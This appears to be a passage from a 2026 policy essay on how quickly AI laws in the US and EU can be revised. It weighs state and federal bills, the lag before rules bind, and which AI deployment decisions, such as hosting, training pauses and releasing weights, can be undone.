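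The AI incidents of 2026 meet some of these conditions. Several bills are ready, and their supporters include safety groups, consumer organizations and even some developers. But the incidents differ from the thalidomide case as it stood by the summer of 1962. They became known gradually, and developers often disclosed them weeks or months late. They also had no victims with injuries that could be photographed, and people still disagree about the cause.

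Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections. The Republicans who had led Congress for two years made no major push for AI safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This isn't necessarily a mandate to prevent rogue agents, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which many people dislike for their use of electricity and water.

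Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

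## Whether rules can change, and steps be undone, fast enough

Even if the new Congress passes an AI law quickly, developers may not have to obey it for a year or more. The revision lag is the time from when a danger could be observed to when a changed rule becomes binding. It includes noticing the danger, agreeing on a change and any grace period. A long lag is tolerable if people can undo what happened in the meantime, so regulators need to know how fast their rules can change and which steps in AI they can reverse.

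### Revision clauses in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed timetable. Every year, the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act. The Commission can itself add high-risk uses and change the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this period to six.

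Changing the EU AI Act's main duties requires ordinary legislation, and the first large change was a postponement. Companies with high-risk systems were due to start complying on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Under the proposal, a preset trigger would have started the duties a set time after the standards became available, with a final deadline in case they were late. Legislators instead chose fixed dates of December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

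The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Eight months is fast for European legislation, and the approaching deadline probably helped. The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. Legislators acted within months against a visible, easily defined harm, but gave companies up to 16 more months to meet duties that covered many harms.

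The state legislature, not the Department of Technology, decides whether to update the definitions in California's SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the department must assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to make changes, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that these definitions decide which companies the law covers. A model counts as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

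Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. The state will publish a yearly summary of reported safety incidents, which should give the law's reviewers new information to consider. But legislators don't have to respond to their recommendations, and many American review programs failed at that stage.

New York's RAISE Act and part of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both laws require large developers to register and help pay for administering the law. Steady funding could spare these states the trouble that reviewers of the American nutrition standards had.

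Only Illinois requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits and the duty to have a safety framework both begin on January 1, 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to prepare, but almost 18 months is generous because the largest developers already have to publish such frameworks in California.

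Companies can revise their own frameworks much faster than states can revise these laws. California doesn't set any particular standard for a framework, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed when considering the bill. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If it loosened its own rules, the state would probably need a new statute to make it tighten them again.

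### The federal bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. After that, the states would regain their powers unless opponents of state regulation won another vote in Congress.

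Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July and Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, sets no expiry date for the override, but the override covers fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Some of the federal duties that replaced them would be stricter. For example, developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California and in the June draft.

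Parts of the July bill are well designed for revision. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the minimum requirements for company frameworks every year. The same official would license the organizations that assess the largest developers, and would have to revoke a license if advances in technology made the holder's methods obsolete.

The threshold for coverage is a weaker part of the bill. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years but can only raise it. The review must take account of more efficient algorithms, but these let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the requirement halves every year. In two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That model would fall below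 the 10²⁶ threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold. California's law and Fiefia's Utah bill use the same number, so several legislatures might have to correct the same mistake.

In November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls this "floor preemption." Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to the changes. The sponsors have proposed three approaches to state law in under six months, which is easy while none of them is binding.

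Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for one national standard. In the debate that Keith describes, he said inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small companies. He gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a company can use for them. Congress could also correct a national rule with one vote, instead of the dozens needed to correct rules state by state. But if Congress couldn't agree, the mistake would remain in force everywhere. If the federal rule were only a minimum, states could strengthen it but not relax it, so they couldn't correct a rule that was too strict.

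Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because they can test different approaches for Congress to build on. For frontier AI, these tests have no good control group, because leading developers operate nationwide, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, and California and New York will regulate the same companies that Illinois audits. Congress could still learn whether the auditors found problems that the companies had left out of their reports.

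### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 AI law shows how much a rule can change before anyone has to follow it. It covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, an apartment or health care. The law required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

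Companies had until February 2026 to prepare for Colorado's AI law. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, then postponed it to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". xAI sued Colorado, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the law on April 27, 2026. Governor Polis signed a replacement 17 days later, before any court had decided whether the original law was constitutional.

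According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies must still keep records and tell people about automated decisions, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). By then, more than two and a half years will have passed since Polis signed the original law.

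Supporters of the replacement can reasonably say that legislators learned something from the delay. The governor's office credited "extensive, thoughtful discussion," as quoted in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between consumer advocates and people worried about the cost to business. Technology companies had warned that the old law would drive firms out of the state. If a law is badly drafted, it makes sense to change it before companies spend money on compliance.

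No company ever had to comply with Colorado's old law, so nobody could learn whether its yearly assessments would have exposed discrimination or what they would have cost. Colorado replaced the law without that evidence, and the new law dropped the assessments, which would have supplied much of it. The state could have learned more by applying the old law to a few large employers for a year before deciding whether to extend it.

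The GW Regulatory Studies Center says that Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed AI legislation because of the threat to their federal funding. The White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which had no opposition in a state House committee but later died in the Senate.

The federal threat can't fully explain why Colorado replaced its AI law, because the governor had doubts about the law in 2024 and legislators were already trying to amend it in 2025. The threat probably affected how much they cut and when. Business lobbying and federal pressure explain the replacement better than learning does.

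### How far AI moves during the lag

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over a lag of *L* months. METR's recent measurements suggest a doubling time of about four months, and its longer record suggests about seven.

| Lag | Example | Growth with 4-month doubling | Growth with 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Longest objection period for a new EU threshold | 2.8 | 1.8 |
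| 12 months | California acts promptly on a recommendation | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | Illinois's wait from signature to audits | 23 | 6 |
| 24 months | California, if a danger appears just after a review | 64 | 11 |
| 36 months | The June draft's bar on state laws | 512 | 35 |

The delay would be 24 months if a danger appeared in January 2027, just after California's first review. The next review might describe it in January 2028, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029. Legislators could act sooner by not waiting for the review, and they can make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

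These figures don't measure danger, so they don't mean that AI would be 512 times as dangerous after three years. The same progress looks much less dramatic on other scales. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test scores has been rising by a steady 14 to 15 points a year, or about 45 points in three years, though it doesn't measure danger either. Success rates also can't keep doubling, because they can't go above 100%.

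Extrapolation also becomes absurd over longer periods. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about a billionfold over the moratorium's ten years. Testers already struggle to measure tasks that take people a few days. Task length is also hardly relevant to a rule like Colorado's, because even a very simple program can discriminate against job applicants.

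The calculation is more useful for setting triggers. If a regulator sets a trigger at a tenth of the task length it considers dangerous, AI will reach the dangerous length in about 13 months if task length doubles every four months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven. A rule that takes two years to change would need a trigger at 1/64 of the dangerous length at the faster rate, or 1/11 at the slower one. A trigger at 1/64 would restrict a great many harmless systems, so regulators would do better to shorten the delay for decisions that are hard to reverse.

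### What can be undone

AI decisions differ greatly in how far anyone can reverse them:

| Decision | How to reverse it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Let a company host a model | Restrict or withdraw it, within hours or days | Harm already done and information already given out |
| Pause training | Resume it | Lost time, and perhaps a lost lead |
| Let dependence on AI grow | Restore the alternatives, over years | Lost skills and higher costs |
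| Let a capability spread | Nobody can; build defenses against it | The capability itself |
| Release a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Every copy |

A company can immediately cut off access to a model it hosts on its own servers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to do this if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if only the company's own staff used it. The developer would have to comply as soon as the order was delivered, so almost all of the delay would come from noticing the danger and deciding to act.

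These orders would expire quickly. A provisional order could last no more than 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. These deadlines protect companies from indefinite shutdowns, but the restriction would also end if the Secretary acted too slowly.

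In the earlier permit example, whether to permit a system now depends partly on how quickly it could be stopped. Suppose the loss from a dangerous system builds up by half a unit a month until someone stops it, instead of being 10 at once. At the original 20% chance of danger, permitting the system now is better than waiting a year for the half-reliable test only if the total loss stays below about 2.2, so someone would have to notice the danger and stop the system in a little over four months. An emergency order could meet that deadline, but California's yearly review could not. Even an emergency order might come too late if the developer didn't disclose the danger. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a delay that long would use up more than 60% of the available time.

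Regulators can therefore rely on correcting many mistakes with hosted models later, if they monitor use closely and can act immediately. They can't rely on this for a model whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Withdrawing a model also can't take back weapon-making instructions from someone who already has them, or stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere.

A training pause is easy to reverse because developers can save a partly trained model and continue later, as OpenAI did in October. The lasting effects for the developer are delay and possibly a lost lead, but an unnecessary pause of a few weeks does the public little harm. A regulator can therefore usually justify ordering a short pause on weak evidence and reconsidering when it knows more.

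Releasing weights is different because anyone can copy them. An emergency order under the July bill would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It usually wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights. The bill lists the release of weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment. But the developer could publish its report and the weights at the same time, so an official who found a serious error in the report would be too late to prevent the release.

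A mandatory wait between the report and the release would give officials that chance. In the permit example, a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefits, so 90 days would lose less than 3%. Open weights let researchers study a model without asking the developer, among other advantages, and a short wait would postpone these only slightly. An error discovered after release would last as long as people kept using copies of the model.

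Withholding one company's weights doesn't stop a capability from spreading, because other developers can build similar models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability today and a legislature took a year to respond, an open model might have had the same ability for eight months before the rule took effect. The rule could still limit later models, but that ability would already be widely available.

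Four months is only a general estimate, and open models may be further behind in a particular skill, especially if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The largest models also need expensive computers, which limits who can run them. Still, a regulator that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model should assume it has only months before open models catch up. It could use that time better by helping defenders repair software or strengthen laboratory security than by starting to draft a law.

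Dependence on AI develops more slowly and has no clear starting date. A hospital might first use AI to check its staff's work, then hire fewer staff, and eventually have nobody who can do the work without it. A regulator could easily reverse the first step, but reversing the last would take years of training new people. Governments may also come to depend on the tax revenue AI brings in. The trade group that Schruers heads estimates that overriding state AI laws would speed up adoption and bring the federal government about $561 billion in extra tax revenue through 2035. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but if even part of that money arrived, a later Congress would find it harder to restrict the systems that produced it.

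Regulators can let organizations depend on AI for a while and reduce that dependence later, as long as they check that this is still possible. They could require hospitals, banks and power companies to run essential services without AI for a day each year. If an organization couldn't do so, the regulator could require it to rebuild that ability before anyone had to withdraw the AI in an emergency.
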